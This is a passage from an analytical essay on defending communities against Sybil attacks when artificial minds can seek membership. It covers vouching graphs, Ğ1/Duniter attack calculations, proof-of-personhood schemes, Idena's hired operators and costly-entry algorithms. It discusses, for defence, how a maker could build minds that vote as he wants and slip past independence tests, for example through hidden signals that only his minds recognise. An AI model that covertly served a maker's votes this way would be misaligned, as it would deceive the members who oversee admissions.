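*Foundation for Genuine Global Identities* (Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon, 2022) also considers a community that removes Sybils as it grows. Before each admission, the community inspects a random member. If that member is a Sybil, the community recognizes it with probability p and expels it along with all the Sybils connected to it. The expected share of Sybils is then at most √(λ/p), where λ is smaller for better-connected graphs. In a typical random graph with 100 links per member, λ is at most about 0.2. Even if inspection never misses a Sybil, the bound is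 about 45%, which is too high for a supermajority rule. If inspection never recognizes a created voter, p is zero and there is no bound.

The same group later restated the growth result in terms of people instead of links. In the version that Poupko, Shapiro and Talmon (2020), in *Sybil-Resilient Coin Minting*, use, a member counts as corrupt after vouching for a Sybil, even by mistake. The measure of connectivity is vertex expansion: in any group of up to half the members, at least a share x must have a link to someone outside the group. Only corrupt members connect Sybils to honest ones. If a share c of all members are corrupt, and they and the Sybils together are at most half of the community, the Sybils' share is therefore at most

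c/x − c.

Simulations suggest that communities can reach x = 2/3. At that value, if a third of the members are corrupt, Sybils can make up another sixth, giving the two groups half the votes. Keeping their combined share to one-third would require at most 222 corrupt members out of 1,000. The three authors assume no means of limiting the number of corrupt members.

That number could rise quickly if members vouched as casually as they vote. In the earlier example, each independent member approved 30% of the attacker's candidates. If those approvals counted as vouches and members judged each candidate separately, 92% of the independent members would have vouched for at least one of the first seven candidates. Vouching therefore needs to require much more of a member than voting yes does.

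The growth rule also lets attackers obstruct admissions. Every member has to meet the solidarity requirement, so a single controlled member could drop most of its links and make the whole community fail the test. Nobody could then join until that member restored its links or the others expelled it. This is much like the veto a controlled member has under unanimity. To prevent it, a designer would need a way to suspend members who fall below the requirement.

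### Five sponsors in a working currency

Some communities already admit people by vouching. Ğ1 is a digital currency that creates money for every member as a kind of basic income, so a person with two accounts gets two incomes. It runs on software called Duniter, and existing members bring in newcomers by certifying that they know them. Isenmann (2025), in *Analysis of the Sybil defense of Duniter-based cryptocurrencies*, calculated how many fake members a group of attackers could create under a simplified version of Ğ1's rules:

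- Every member needs certifications from at least five others.
- A member can give at most 100 certifications.
- At least 80% of the well-connected members, called referents, must be connected to each member by a chain of no more than five certifications.

A referent is someone who has given and received at least n^(1/5) certifications, where n is the number of members. With 2,590 members, that means five of each. (Isenmann's definition has −1/5 as the exponent, which seems to be a slip, since it would make almost everyone a referent.)

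Douceur's vouching lemma shows that requiring a fixed number of sponsors, here five, is a weak defense if sponsors can vouch without limit. Limiting each member to 100 certifications makes them scarce. But each fake member also gets 100 to give, so the attackers' supply grows as they use it to admit more fake members.

Isenmann's best attack uses as few of the original attackers' certifications as possible. After the first few fakes, each new one needs only one certification from an attacker and can get the other four from recent fakes. Let c be the number of certifications that the attackers have left, m the number a newcomer needs, and D the most that anyone can give. The number of fakes within k steps of the attackers is then at most

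c × ((D − m + 1)^k − 1)/(D − m).

For example, suppose a newcomer needs two certifications, each member can give at most four, and fakes can be at most two steps from the attackers. Two attackers start with eight certifications between them and use one each to admit the first fake. Each of the remaining six admits another fake, whose second certification comes from the fake admitted just before it. The first generation therefore has seven fakes, which started with 28 certifications and have used six, leaving 22. The first fake in the second generation uses two of these. Each later one uses one, plus one from the fake admitted just before it, so the second generation has 21 fakes. In total, the two attackers have created 28 fakes, close to the formula's limit of 32.

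With Ğ1's numbers, each generation can be about 96 times as large as the last. Isenmann puts the worst case at roughly 2 × 10^10 fake members, while the formula gives about 4.3 × 10^10 for five attackers with all 500 certifications unused. Both numbers exceed Earth's human population. But the worst case requires every referent to have certified every attacker personally. Isenmann considers this unrealistic, because people can maintain only about 150 stable relationships and under Ğ1's licence members should certify only people they know well enough.

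To get a more realistic figure, Isenmann simulated attacks by 100,000 random groups of five members on the actual Ğ1 graph from April 2020, when it had 2,590 members. The groups used a simple strategy: each admitted as many fakes as it could, then every five fakes admitted 100 more until the distance rule stopped them. Typical groups created about 100 fakes, which is a single generation, since five attackers have 500 certifications and each fake uses five. A few groups reached about 1,500.

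Isenmann concludes that the graph rules can prevent large attacks in practice. The typical result supports this, since 100 fakes and five attackers would make up only about 4% of the enlarged community. But 1,500 fakes would bring the attackers' share to 37%, more than a supermajority rule can withstand. An organized attacker would look for one of the well-placed groups, or try to get its own members into such positions, rather than pick five members at random. The simple strategy also wastes certifications, so a cleverer one might do better.

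The model leaves out the waiting times between certifications, which would slow an attack, and Duniter's removal of members who no longer satisfy the distance rule. Isenmann thinks the second omission may favour the defenders in the model. In the real system, attackers could create so many fake referents that some honest members would no longer be close enough to 80% of all referents and would lose their membership.

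### Sybils with real friends

Early tests of graph-based defenses mostly used Sybils that the researchers had added to real networks. Yang and colleagues studied Sybils that other people had created on Renren, a Chinese social network with 120 million users. Renren gave them data on more than 660,000 accounts it had banned by early 2011.

More than 70% of these Sybils had befriended only ordinary users. Users accepted 26% of friend requests from a sample of 1,000 Sybils, compared with 79% of requests from normal accounts. Many Sybils used photographs of attractive young people and approached popular users, who were more willing to accept strangers.

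Some Sybils did form connected groups, but even these had far more links to ordinary users than to one another. The largest group contained 63,541 Sybils, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 attack edges. That is about 155 attack edges per Sybil, so a limit of one vote per attack edge would not have excluded any of them. Most links between Sybils seem to have been accidental. The software that managed the accounts looked for popular users to befriend, and some of those were other Sybils.

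The data may exaggerate how well Sybils blend in, because they include only accounts that Renren caught. Renren's newest detector checked, among other things, whether an account's friends knew one another, and Sybils in a tight cluster might have passed that check. However, that detector caught only about 100,000 of the banned accounts, and Renren found the rest by other methods.

It is less clear how far the evidence applies to a serious vouching rule. Accepting a friend request on Renren took no effort and certified nothing. *Sybil-Resilient Coin Minting* describes a network built for governance, whose members vouch for others only after checking their identities. People would probably be more careful there than on a site where they collect friends. So the Renren study is strong evidence against counting friendships as vouches, but weaker evidence against asking members for a formal guarantee.

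Even with careful vouching, these methods are limited because they look for groups. *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) argues that graph analysis can at best find large Sybil regions with few links to honest users, and can't identify individual Sybils. Suppose 200 members of a community each introduce one created mind to their own circle of friends. The attacker gains 200 votes, but an algorithm has no dense region to find because each newcomer is linked to real people.

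Schoenebeck, Snook and Yu, in *Sybil Detection Using Latent Network Structure*, report that methods based on conductance miss a simple kind of attack that has occurred in online systems. Prost describes these as attacks at the periphery of the network. The periphery is probably hard to defend because an honest newcomer there may also have only a few links to the centre.

Honest people also create bottlenecks by living in separate communities. Suppose a set consists of two towns of 500 people, and each person has 19 links within her own town and one to the other. The conductance is then at most 500/10,000, or 0.05. Everyone has the same number of links, so a = 1, and keeping attackers below one-third requires a conductance of more than 2g, so the guarantee fails once 2.5% of honest members' links are attack edges. The townspeople could raise the conductance by vouching for strangers in the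 other town, but then their vouches would be worth less.

A method that starts from trusted members in one town may also treat honest people in the other as suspicious. The same could happen to built minds that mostly know one another because humans avoid them, since on the graph they might look exactly like a maker's Sybils. If vouching decides who gets protection, the members could exclude unpopular minds that nobody is controlling.

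An attacker could also create a mind that behaves well for years, earns trust and then starts vouching for its maker's other minds. Links to it would look harmless until then. With a conductance of 0.2 and a = 1/2, an attack-edge share of 5% limits attackers to one-third of the membership. If another 5% of honest members' links turn out to lead to such minds, the limit rises to one-half. The theorem is still correct, because its definition of an attack edge includes links to members who will vouch for Sybils later. But no one can measure the share of attack edges when deciding whom to admit.

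### If created minds can win trust

Shahaf and colleagues say the agents in their model are best thought of as people, or other physical beings that nobody can duplicate, not as software agents. They describe four levels of guarantee that one member can give about another. At the lowest level, she confirms that the other person controls a particular cryptographic key. At the second, she also confirms that the same person declared the key as an identity. At the third, she vouches that it is the person's first identity. At the highest, she also vouches that the person is honest and will never create a Sybil, which she has to take on trust.

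An independent member could truthfully make the first three guarantees about a built mind. She may have known it for years, and it may have only one identity. The fourth comes closer to what a protected set needs, but a mind could keep that promise and still vote as its maker intended.

If created minds are good company, attack edges may stop being scarce. In the earlier example, the attacker added 10,000 minds to its original 286 members, and 714 members remained independent. Suppose each of the 714 comes to trust 15 of the attacker's minds, about a tenth of the relationships a person can maintain. That makes 10,710 attack edges, more than the attacker's total of 10,286 minds. At one vote per attack edge, the limit would no longer keep any of the attacker's minds from voting. This could happen without anyone lying to the independent members, although an attacker could also win trust by persuasion.

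Penalties for bad vouching help only if someone can show that a vouch was bad. Under the rules in *Sybil-Resilient Coin Minting*, members linked to an exposed Sybil together forfeit two future coins for every coin the Sybil received. This gives members a good reason to check for duplicate accounts. But a created mind may have no duplicate to expose, and members would have to agree that its votes belonged to its maker before they could fine anyone.

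A strict budget of vouches would still limit the number of newcomers. Suppose each of the 1,000 founders can vouch ten times in total, each newcomer needs vouches from five founders, and newcomers cannot vouch. Then at most 2,000 newcomers can ever join, even if someone builds a billion agents. Unlike Duniter's cap, this limit does not grow with the membership.

But the budget doesn't determine whose candidates receive the vouches. If the attacker's 286 founders vouch only for its candidates, and the 714 independent founders give those candidates 30% of their vouches, about half of all vouches go to the attacker's candidates. Once the founders have used all their vouches, the attacker controls about 1,286 of 3,000 members, or 43%. If members have equal votes, this is well above the one-third limit, though the attacker can't yet admit candidates alone under majority rule. Its share would be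 higher if the independent founders left unused some of the vouches they would have given to other candidates.

The independent founders could improve on this only by vouching more selectively. To do that, they would need to know whether a candidate's maker had shaped how it would vote, and they might not learn this even after years of friendship with the candidate.

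## Testing whether a candidate is a separate person

Members may not be able to tell from friendship whether a maker controls a candidate's vote, so they might prefer to test the candidate directly. Designers of online voting have developed tests, called proof of personhood, to give each human being exactly one account. The name comes from *Proof-of-Personhood*, a 2017 paper in which Maria Borge and colleagues proposed a cryptocurrency that would give power to people instead of to whoever owned the most computers or coins.

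Siddarth, Ivliev and colleagues (2020) argue in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that an identifier should be both unique, so that no two people share it, and singular, so that nobody holds more than one. A good test is therefore a task that is easy for a person to do once but hard to do twice.

In *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, the computer scientist Bryan Ford sets four criteria for such tests. Inclusion means that any real human can take part, whatever her wealth, nationality or papers. Equality means that everyone has one vote and nobody can buy more. Security means that attackers cannot steal a person's vote or forge extra voters. Privacy covers freedom from bribery and coercion as well as surveillance, because anyone who can see how a person votes can pressure her.

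### Counting bodies in one place

Ford prefers the pseudonym party, which he helped to invent. People gather in an enclosed space, and the organisers close the entrances at a fixed deadline. Everyone then leaves one at a time, and an organiser scans one code from each person's phone. The organisers publish the list of codes, and anyone who was there can check its length against the number of people. Each code is a random number that serves as a voting token until the next party. Nobody shows identification, and people can even wear masks. Many cities can hold parties at once if they all close their doors at the same moment, so that nobody can attend two.

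This shows that there were as many human bodies as tokens. The method relies on eyewitnesses instead of a central authority, but corrupt organisers could invent a whole party and fake the video. To guard against this, Ford would choose volunteers by lottery and send them secretly to observe parties in other cities. The method is weakest on inclusion, since prisoners cannot come and people working shifts may miss the deadline.

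An attacker could also pay real people to attend and hand over their tokens. To counter this, Ford proposes a private booth where a machine prints one real token and several fakes. Only the voter knows which is which, so she can sell a fake and vote as she likes with the real one. He describes the booth's design as work in progress.

### Comparing bodies with a database

In biometric enrolment, a machine scans a person's irises, fingerprints or face, turns the scan into a numerical template and compares it with the templates of everyone already enrolled. If nothing matches, the person gets an account. Members have to trust the machine, its operator and whoever keeps the database. India's Aadhaar programme has enrolled more than a billion people this way.

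Iris checks produce more false matches as the database grows. Ford puts the error rate of good iris recognition at about 1 false match in 100,000 comparisons. At that rate, an honest newcomer would have about a 1% chance of accidentally matching someone in a database of 1,000 members, and would match about 10,000 people in a database of a billion. With a founding list of every living human, each iris would produce about 80,000 false matches.

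Aadhaar uses two irises and ten fingerprints, and looks for people who match on several of them. If errors in the two irises were independent, a newcomer to a database of a billion would wrongly match somebody on both only about one time in ten. But requiring several matches lets a cheat enrol a false identity with one of his own fingerprints and invented data for the rest. One matching finger is too little for the system to flag him, but it lets him use the account later if the system checks only that finger.

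Ford thinks biometrics can meet the equality criterion but definitely fail on privacy, because the system needs a searchable database of everyone's body and people cannot replace their irises if the data is stolen. World ID, from a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, is meant to reduce this risk. A device called the Orb scans a person's eyes, and the system keeps a code derived from the image instead of the image itself. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that World ID had more than 3 million participants by late 2023. The project expected determined attackers to fool or compromise some Orbs, according to its white paper.

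They also describe a simpler attack, which is to buy other people's accounts. In May 2023 journalists found sellers on Chinese websites offering World ID accounts that apparently came from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. The secret key that controls an account isn't connected to the owner's eyes, so a buyer with the key can use the account without them. Each account still corresponded to one real person, but somebody else controlled it.

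### Videos that anyone can challenge

Proof of Humanity relies on other users to spot cheats. An applicant submits a video of herself with a deposit, and at least one verified member vouches for her. For several days, any verified member can challenge the application. If Kleros, an online court, agrees that the applicant broke the rules, the challenger takes her deposit. Otherwise she gets it back, along with an account that earns a regular income in the system's currency.

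Passing the test shows that enough people found a video convincing and that nobody successfully objected. Ford sees two weaknesses in such tests, which are that software may soon produce fake people who look as convincing as real ones, and that applicants choose when to take the test, so one person can take it repeatedly under different names. To catch a repeat applicant, a challenger has to notice the resemblance between the videos. In at least one challenge before Kleros, a member was accused of running sockpuppets. Ohlhaver and colleagues note that the organisation governing Proof of Humanity has since moved away from one vote per person.

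Other schemes require people to take the test at the same time but let them miss some sessions. If each identity has to attend only half of them, one hired helper can maintain two. In a scheme called Pseudonym Pairs, users verify each other in random pairs by video chat. An attacker with a tenth of the identities has about a one in ten chance of drawing another of his own, and then nobody needs to appear at all. With groups of four the chance falls to about 1 in 1,000. (Ford's figure of 0.01% seems to be a slip.)

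He rates each method by what a well-designed version could achieve:

| Method | Inclusion | Equality | Security | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-person gatherings | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biometric enrolment | Doubtful | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Government identity documents | No | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |
| Verification by other users online | Doubtful | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |

The perfect score for gatherings is perhaps generous, given the people who cannot attend and the unfinished booth.

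### Idena and its hired humans

Idena, a cryptocurrency launched in August 2019, came closer than most systems to ensuring that each account belonged to a different person. At a fixed hour every one to three weeks, all users had two minutes to solve six puzzles. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, only one of which formed a story that a human would recognise. Since everyone took the test at once, few people could pass it for two accounts, and very few for three. Verified accounts received a regular payment and a vote.

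Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of what each account earned, and the owner could withdraw this money only by destroying the account. A buyer therefore had to worry that the seller would destroy the account after the sale and take the locked money.

Bots did not succeed in creating Idena accounts up to May 2022, when the study by Ohlhaver and colleagues ends. But in December 2020 a Russian operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 people willing to solve the puzzles, or find others to do so, for local pay. These people passed the test, but the operator controlled their accounts. Some used altered software that hid their secret keys from them, so they may not have known they had an account to control. An Egyptian operator shared pictures of children taking part.

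The business needed very little money. An account usually earned $2 to $14 per session, and a session took half an hour at most. The study puts median hourly wages at $2.18 in Russia and $0.72 in Indonesia. Siddarth and colleagues had written in 2020 that the reward should be large enough to make membership worth more than selling out. But at Idena the reward attracted operators, who could pay poor people more than their usual wage and still make a profit.

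By May 2022, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of Idena's accounts and about 48% of its payments. Three of them controlled 19% of accounts. Mikhail Nikulin, who founded Idena, and Paula Berman both co-wrote the study and hold Idena's currency. This makes their admission that the original design failed more believable, though Idena had adopted a different design by the time they made it.

The evidence that operators held the keys is strong. Accounts in the same pool acted simultaneously or one after another, and their money flowed to the operator. It is harder to know what the account holders had agreed to. The same transactions would appear if well-informed people had hired an operator to save themselves trouble. Ohlhaver and colleagues infer that most were "puppets" because they found no advertising for such a service, no complaints from customers, and several operators who openly said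 they paid people to take the test. That is reasonable, but it infers what many people agreed to from the behaviour of their accounts.

Personhood tests are designed to exclude forged persons, which are accounts with no separate human behind them. A hired person is a real human who passes the test honestly and then lets somebody else decide what the account does. Idena largely kept out forged persons, but its accounts still came under other people's control. Ohlhaver and colleagues think that discouraging the sale of accounts may have encouraged hiring, because hiring was the next cheapest way to cheat.

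### Credentials from an issuer

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose that governments or other trusted organisations certify people as human. An issuer first checks, partly offline, that the applicant is human and that it has not already given her a credential. The applicant keeps the credential on her phone. When a website asks for it, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that she holds a valid credential without revealing anything else about her. The website also receives a pseudonym that is always the same for her on that site and different on every other site.

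The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link that person's activity across websites, even if the websites and the issuer work together. It relies on the fact that AI systems in 2024 could not pass for a human in the physical world or break the best cryptography. Critch, whose definition of boundaries opened the discussion of protected sets, is one of about 32 contributors.

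The cryptography protects a credential only after it has been issued. Ford objects to government documents because a fraudster needs to bribe or fool just one official, and the same objection applies to officials who issue credentials. Having several issuers, as Adler and colleagues want, reduces the power of each but weakens the limit of one credential per person. With five issuers, one woman could hold five credentials, and because of the privacy rules no one could tell they were all hers. To keep that limit, an admission vote would have to accept credentials from only one issuer, or from issuers that never serve the same people.

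In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) keep the trusted issuers and try to build a rigorous foundation for proving that a user is real, unique and reputable. *De-SyRIS* (Ľaš, Homoliak and Mariani, 2026) does without issuers. People who know each other verify each other's faces, and software searches the network of connections for Sybils. Its authors ran a prototype on simulated networks of 1,000 entities, which tests the software but not how carefully real people would check faces. Neither approach obviously stops a hired person from handing over control after passing the test.

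Credentials could also help with AI agents that act for people. Adler and colleagues say credentials would reduce abuses such as agents misrepresenting whose goals they serve. An agent might, for example, carry a proof derived from its user's credential. A user with 10,000 such agents would still have only one vote on an admission. This is the shared-vote rule with humans as the only ancestors. It suits software that just does what its user wants, but a mind with its own interests would always have to vote under someone else's name.

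### Minds without a body

All these tests depend on facts about human bodies. There is only one of each body, it can be in only one place at a time, and its irises are hard to change. A mind that runs on a computer may have none of these limits.

Suppose members gave created minds Idena's two-minute test, with puzzles suited to them. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would experience those two minutes as about 33 hours, and could take the test for a thousand identities in turn. An in-person gathering would also fail if one mind could operate several robots. The equivalent of biometrics would be to compare the minds' programs, but their maker could change unimportant details until two copies no longer matched. If members then rejected anything broadly similar, they would exclude separate minds that shared a design.

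A test could require each mind to run on its own sealed computer, with a secret key built into the chip. This would count computers rather than persons, so a rich maker of minds could buy as many places as he liked. It would also make the chip's manufacturer a central authority, and Ford doubts that any such hardware can withstand a determined attacker who possesses it.

The designer could avoid these problems by testing only for humans. Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being, and explicitly take no view on whether future AI systems could be persons in the moral or legal sense. That is sensible for a website trying to keep out bots, but a designer who uses the same test to decide whom to protect is taking a view, because every created mind fails it, however much it can suffer. If the test decides only who votes, exclusion harms created minds less, but an attacker can still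 hire humans, as Idena's operators did.

### Two real minds, one decision

A created mind can have any of three properties without the others: being a real subject with experiences of its own, being countable as one voter, and making up its own mind. Humans have the first two and are usually presumed to have the third, so it is easy to treat the three as one.

Suppose an engineer builds two minds, Mira and Tomas. They run on separate computers, have different memories and tastes, and can both suffer. Neither has a second account or lies about anything. But the engineer has built both to approve of any candidate he puts forward, so he has two votes on admissions. Even perfect tests for experience and for duplicates would not detect this.

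Members cannot solve this by making either test more accurate, since both tests have already given the right answer. They need to know something else, which is whether the votes depend on what the engineer wants. Critch's measure of infiltration suggests a way to write this down. Let V be a member's vote, W what the engineer wants, and X everything that bears on whether the candidate should join, including any good arguments the engineer has given. The vote is independent of the engineer if

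I(V ; W | X) = 0.

This condition means that someone who knew the case for and against the candidate could not predict the vote any better by also learning what the engineer wanted. Two honest members who both recognise a deserving candidate will vote alike and still satisfy it. Mira and Tomas fail it because they would have voted the other way if the engineer had.

Mira and Tomas can still have full protection, because protection depends on whether they are real subjects. If each citizen can claim a share of resources, it matters that each mind is counted once, since a mind listed twice could claim two shares. An equal vote also requires independence, which protection and a share of resources do not.

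### Tests of independence

Nobody can observe W or X directly, so members would have to look for signs. The simplest is a shared origin. Members could treat all minds from one maker as a single voter until they had reason to do otherwise. That would catch Mira and Tomas if the engineer admitted to building both, but he could hide the connection by selling one through another company first. It would also give each mind a smaller share of a vote the more minds its maker built. If five companies built a million minds between them, those minds would have five votes, even if they disagreed with each other. The test would also miss a maker who recruits existing members, because they wouldn't share an origin.

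Members could instead compare voting records, but this works badly for pairs. Suppose each of the 714 independent members in the earlier example approves any candidate with probability 0.3. Two of them would agree on a given candidate 58% of the time, and on 20 candidates in a row about once in 54,000 times. With 254,541 possible pairs, nearly five would be expected to have identical records by chance.

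The number of honest pairs with identical records rises steeply if members judge well. Suppose half of all candidates are deserving, and each member approves 90% of the deserving ones and 10% of the others. Two honest members would then agree 82% of the time, and about 4,800 honest pairs would have identical records after 20 votes. The engineer could instruct his minds to vote like typical members except on his own candidates. If he put forward two of the 20, any two of his minds would agree on 16.8 votes on average, compared with 16.4 for two honest members.

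Looking at a large group is more effective, provided that someone knows who made each candidate. If 286 members approve every candidate from one maker while the others approve 30% of them, the difference is clearly not due to chance. The attacker can make the pattern less obvious by having each of his members oppose a fifth of his candidates at random, but he then needs 400 members out of 1,000, instead of 286, to get his average candidate admitted under simple majority rule.

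To detect a controlled group from its votes, someone has to see the ballots. Landowners could control the electors they created partly because voting was public, and any record detailed enough to reveal a controlled group might also help an attacker check whether the people he paid had obeyed. Ford's booth prevents this checking, but it does little about Mira and Tomas, who would use their real tokens as the engineer hoped.

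Even accurate records leave the question of what to do about agreement. Ohlhaver and colleagues suggest giving less influence to people whose views are closely correlated, and more to proposals that win support from groups that usually disagree. They offer only a sketch, so it is worth trying a standard formula from statistics, by which m voters with an average correlation of ρ between them count as

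m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent voters. If they always vote alike, they count as one. But the 714 members who judge candidates well have a correlation of 0.64, and so would count as about 1.6 voters between them. If the attacker's 286 minds tossed coins on everything except his two candidates, their correlation would be only 0.09 and they would count as nearly 11. A rule meant to weaken the attacker would give him a large majority, because it treats people who respond to the same facts as if they obeyed the same master.

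A better formula would ignore agreement that comes from the candidate's merits, but members would first have to agree on what those merits are. Giving extra weight to support from opposing groups has a different weakness. The engineer could build two families of minds that disagree about everything except his candidates, and the rule would count their joint approval as unusually broad consensus. An ordinary religious minority or political party, which has no maker to arrange its disagreements, might lose influence merely because its members think alike.

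Investigators could also search for a common controller directly. Ohlhaver and colleagues traced transfers that linked Idena's 31 largest pools, and concluded that only 23 separate operators ran them. Such a search can expose an operator who holds other people's keys or sends them instructions. But the engineer may never contact Mira and Tomas again after building them, so there may be no payments or messages to find.

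A more direct test would be to change what members believe about the engineer's wishes. Organisers could show members the same candidate, telling some that the engineer had proposed it and others that a stranger had. If Mira approves 95% of the candidates attributed to him and 30% of equally good ones that are not, her vote probably depends on him. But he could get around the test by hiding a signal in his real candidates that only the minds he created recognise. A daughter who trusts her mother's judgement would also fail a similar test, though most people would still consider her a separate person.

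In March 2021, Idena got operators to identify themselves by letting accounts join a pool. Pooling saved the operator the expense of running a separate computer for each account, but the whole pool had a single vote. By May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts contained 61% of all accounts but had only 2.4% of the votes. People who ran their own accounts had 27% of accounts and 89% of votes, so they were able to change Idena's rules.

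This worked because the operators mostly wanted money. They could have left the pool arrangement and recovered a vote for each account after three more sessions, but the study found none who did. Someone trying to capture a protected set wants the votes, so a discount on computers would hardly persuade them to give those up.

If members cannot identify the controlled minds, they could limit the votes of created minds as a group. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, describes a design goal called bounded influence, which is to keep AI voting power below a fixed fraction of the total. It discusses five systems for using AI in governance and reports that no organisation has yet used any of them for decisions with real stakes. With 750 human voters and a limit of one quarter, created minds would share 250 votes however many there were, so 10,000 of them would have a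 fortieth of a vote each.

The limit holds even if one maker controls every created mind, and members can enforce it with existing tests, which only need to distinguish humans from everyone else. But it is unfair to created minds that think for themselves, and becomes more unfair as their number grows. It also doesn't count the humans an attacker has hired. If he controls the votes of all 250 created minds and pays 100 of the 750 humans, he has 35% of the total. Above one third, no threshold can guarantee both that most independent members support each newcomer admitted and that he cannot block the newcomers they want.

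## Making admission costly, slow and reversible

Members who cannot tell which candidates a maker controls can still require every candidate to give something up to enter, limit how many join at a time, or keep the right to undo an admission later. Computer scientists have studied the first option in most detail. They usually use resource burning, in which each identity must prove that it has used up something scarce, such as processor time, storage, bandwidth or human effort. A common example is a puzzle that a computer can solve only by trying many numbers. The survey *Resource Burning for Permissionless Systems* (2020) connects the method with economists' work on costly signalling, where a signal is believable because the sender must give something up to send it.

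These measures also burden honest participants. Most schemes burden them at least as much as the attacker, even when nobody is attacking.

### An entry price that rises under attack

Gupta, Saia and Young (2020), in *Bankrupting Sybil Despite Churn*, describe an algorithm called ERGO that makes an attack cost the attacker much more than it costs everyone else. One unit of cost is the work of solving the easiest puzzle. The algorithm works like this:

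1. At the start, every identity solves a one-unit puzzle.
2. ERGO estimates how fast honest identities join. Whenever joins and departures have changed the membership by five-eighths of its current size, it divides that size by the time since the last estimate.
3. A newcomer pays one unit, plus one more for each identity that joined recently. "Recently" means since the last retest and within the time it usually takes for one honest newcomer to arrive.
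4. When joins and departures since the last retest exceed one-eleventh of the membership, every member must solve a one-unit puzzle at the same moment. ERGO removes anyone who does not finish in time.

In quiet periods a newcomer pays a unit or two. If an attacker adds 140 identities to a set of 10,000 in the time it takes for one honest newcomer to arrive, the attacker pays 1 + 2 + … + 140, or 9,870 units, and an honest newcomer who arrives just afterwards pays 141. Doubling the number of identities would multiply the attacker's cost by about four and the honest newcomer's by about two.

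Let T be the attacker's spending per second and J the number of honest identities that join per second. Gupta and colleagues prove that honest identities together spend on the order of

√(TJ) + J

units per second. If T = 10,000 and J = 1, that is about 101 units. (Their full theorem has J + 1 in place of J under the root, which gives about 142.)

These figures leave out constants, which matter in practice. In a set of 10,000, a retest costs about 10,000 units and happens about every 910 changes, so each join adds about 11 units in retesting costs. The attack with 140 identities therefore costs the membership about 1,500 units in retests, plus the 141 that the newcomer pays, which is still far less than the attacker pays. In simulations based on how users join and leave four real networks, ERGO cost honest users as little as a hundredth of what earlier defences did.

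It would be hard to do much better this way. Gupta, Saia and Young show in *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) that any defence that charges for entry and retests everyone after a fixed share of the membership has changed must, during some attacks, make honest identities spend at least on the order of √(TJ) + J.

ERGO also keeps the attacker below one-sixth of the membership, well under the one-third limit for a supermajority rule. But this assumes the attacker can solve at most 1/18 of the puzzles when everyone is solving one at once. In a set of 1,000, the attacker then has at most 55 members after a retest. Even if the next 91 membership changes are all attacker identities joining, the attacker has 146 of 1,091 members, or 13.4%, when the next retest begins.

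### What created minds would have to spend

The assumption about resources is doubtful when the attacker can build minds. If the scarce resource is processor time, a creator with enough computers to run 10,000 minds probably has enough to solve 10,000 easy puzzles. If 714 independent members can solve one puzzle each, the creator keeps 10,000 of 10,714 places after a retest, or 93%.

Creators may also pay less per mind than a designer expects, because one purchase can serve many identities. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 2013–14 prices for verifying Google accounts by phone. A code that verified one account cost 14 cents. A SIM card cost up to 42 cents but could verify at least five accounts, at 8.4 cents each. Raising the price of a code by a cent would have charged people with one account more without affecting anyone who used a SIM card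 to verify several. Limiting each number to three accounts would have removed the SIM buyer's saving without raising the price of a single account.

Copies of a built mind could share costs on a much larger scale. Suppose it costs $1 million to train a mind and $10 to set up each copy. A single copy would cost $1,000,010, but 10,000 copies would cost $110 each. A designer who based the entry price on the cost of building one mind would greatly overestimate the cost of an attack.

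A one-time price also matters less the longer a vote lasts. If a vote costs 1,200 units and its holder uses it for a century, the price is one unit a month. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes requiring new work from each identity in every period. At the start of a period, the system publishes a new random number. Each identity combines it with its own key and performs a calculation whose steps a computer must do one after another, so adding processors does not speed it up. All results are due at the same time. Because the number is new and each key is different, nobody can do the work in advance or use one result for two identities.

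Ordinary puzzles let special hardware do the work of thousands or even millions of honest computers. With this calculation, a fast processor gains only a factor of about 2 to 8, or perhaps 28 if somebody designed a chip for it. But Maleki and colleagues put the cost of ten-second tests every hour below one cent per identity per month. Ten thousand identities would therefore cost less than $100 a month, or a few hundred dollars if the attacker rented processors only for the tests.

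The number of processors an attacker needs at one moment is a better barrier, but its strength depends on how many honest identities there are. With 714 independent members, an attacker needs 357 identities to control one third of the active total. If its processors are seven times as fast as the members', it needs only 51 processors. If eight billion humans took the same test, it would need more than 500 million processors.

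Admission could instead require human effort, which a creator cannot manufacture. *Human Challenge Oracle* (2026) proposes tasks that humans can solve in real time and software cannot. Each person can complete only a few in a given period, so an attacker needs more human helpers as it adds identities. But a fast created mind could perhaps solve these tasks for many identities in turn, as it could with Idena's puzzles. If created minds can't solve them, an honest created mind has to find a human to take its test.

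A rule could instead require each candidate to spend 50 hours with randomly chosen members. If each of the 714 independent members gave ten hours a year, they could assess about 140 candidates annually. The creator cannot buy more of their time, but the rule places most of the burden on the people it is supposed to protect.

Any price also excludes poor candidates. ERGO limits what honest identities spend in total, but it doesn't ensure that each can afford her share. During the attack with 140 identities, a newcomer who could pay only 20 units would have to wait, and an attacker could keep her out for as long as it was willing to pay to keep the price high. A newly built mind may own nothing, so it could join only if its maker or somebody else paid. Minds with rich makers would then join more easily than minds whose makers had abandoned them.

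These are good reasons to charge for votes and leave protection free. The members could also charge the candidate's creator and let independent members waive the fee. But waivers bring back the original problem, because members can misjudge who deserves a waiver just as they can misjudge candidates.

### Limits on growth

A growth cap works even if the attacker is rich. Suppose membership can grow by at most 5% a period, the attacker starts with 286 of 1,000 members, and its candidates fill every new place.

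| Periods | Members (about) | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 28.6% |
| 2 | 1,102 | 35.2% |
| 8 | 1,477 | 51.7% |
| 16 | 2,182 | 67.3% |

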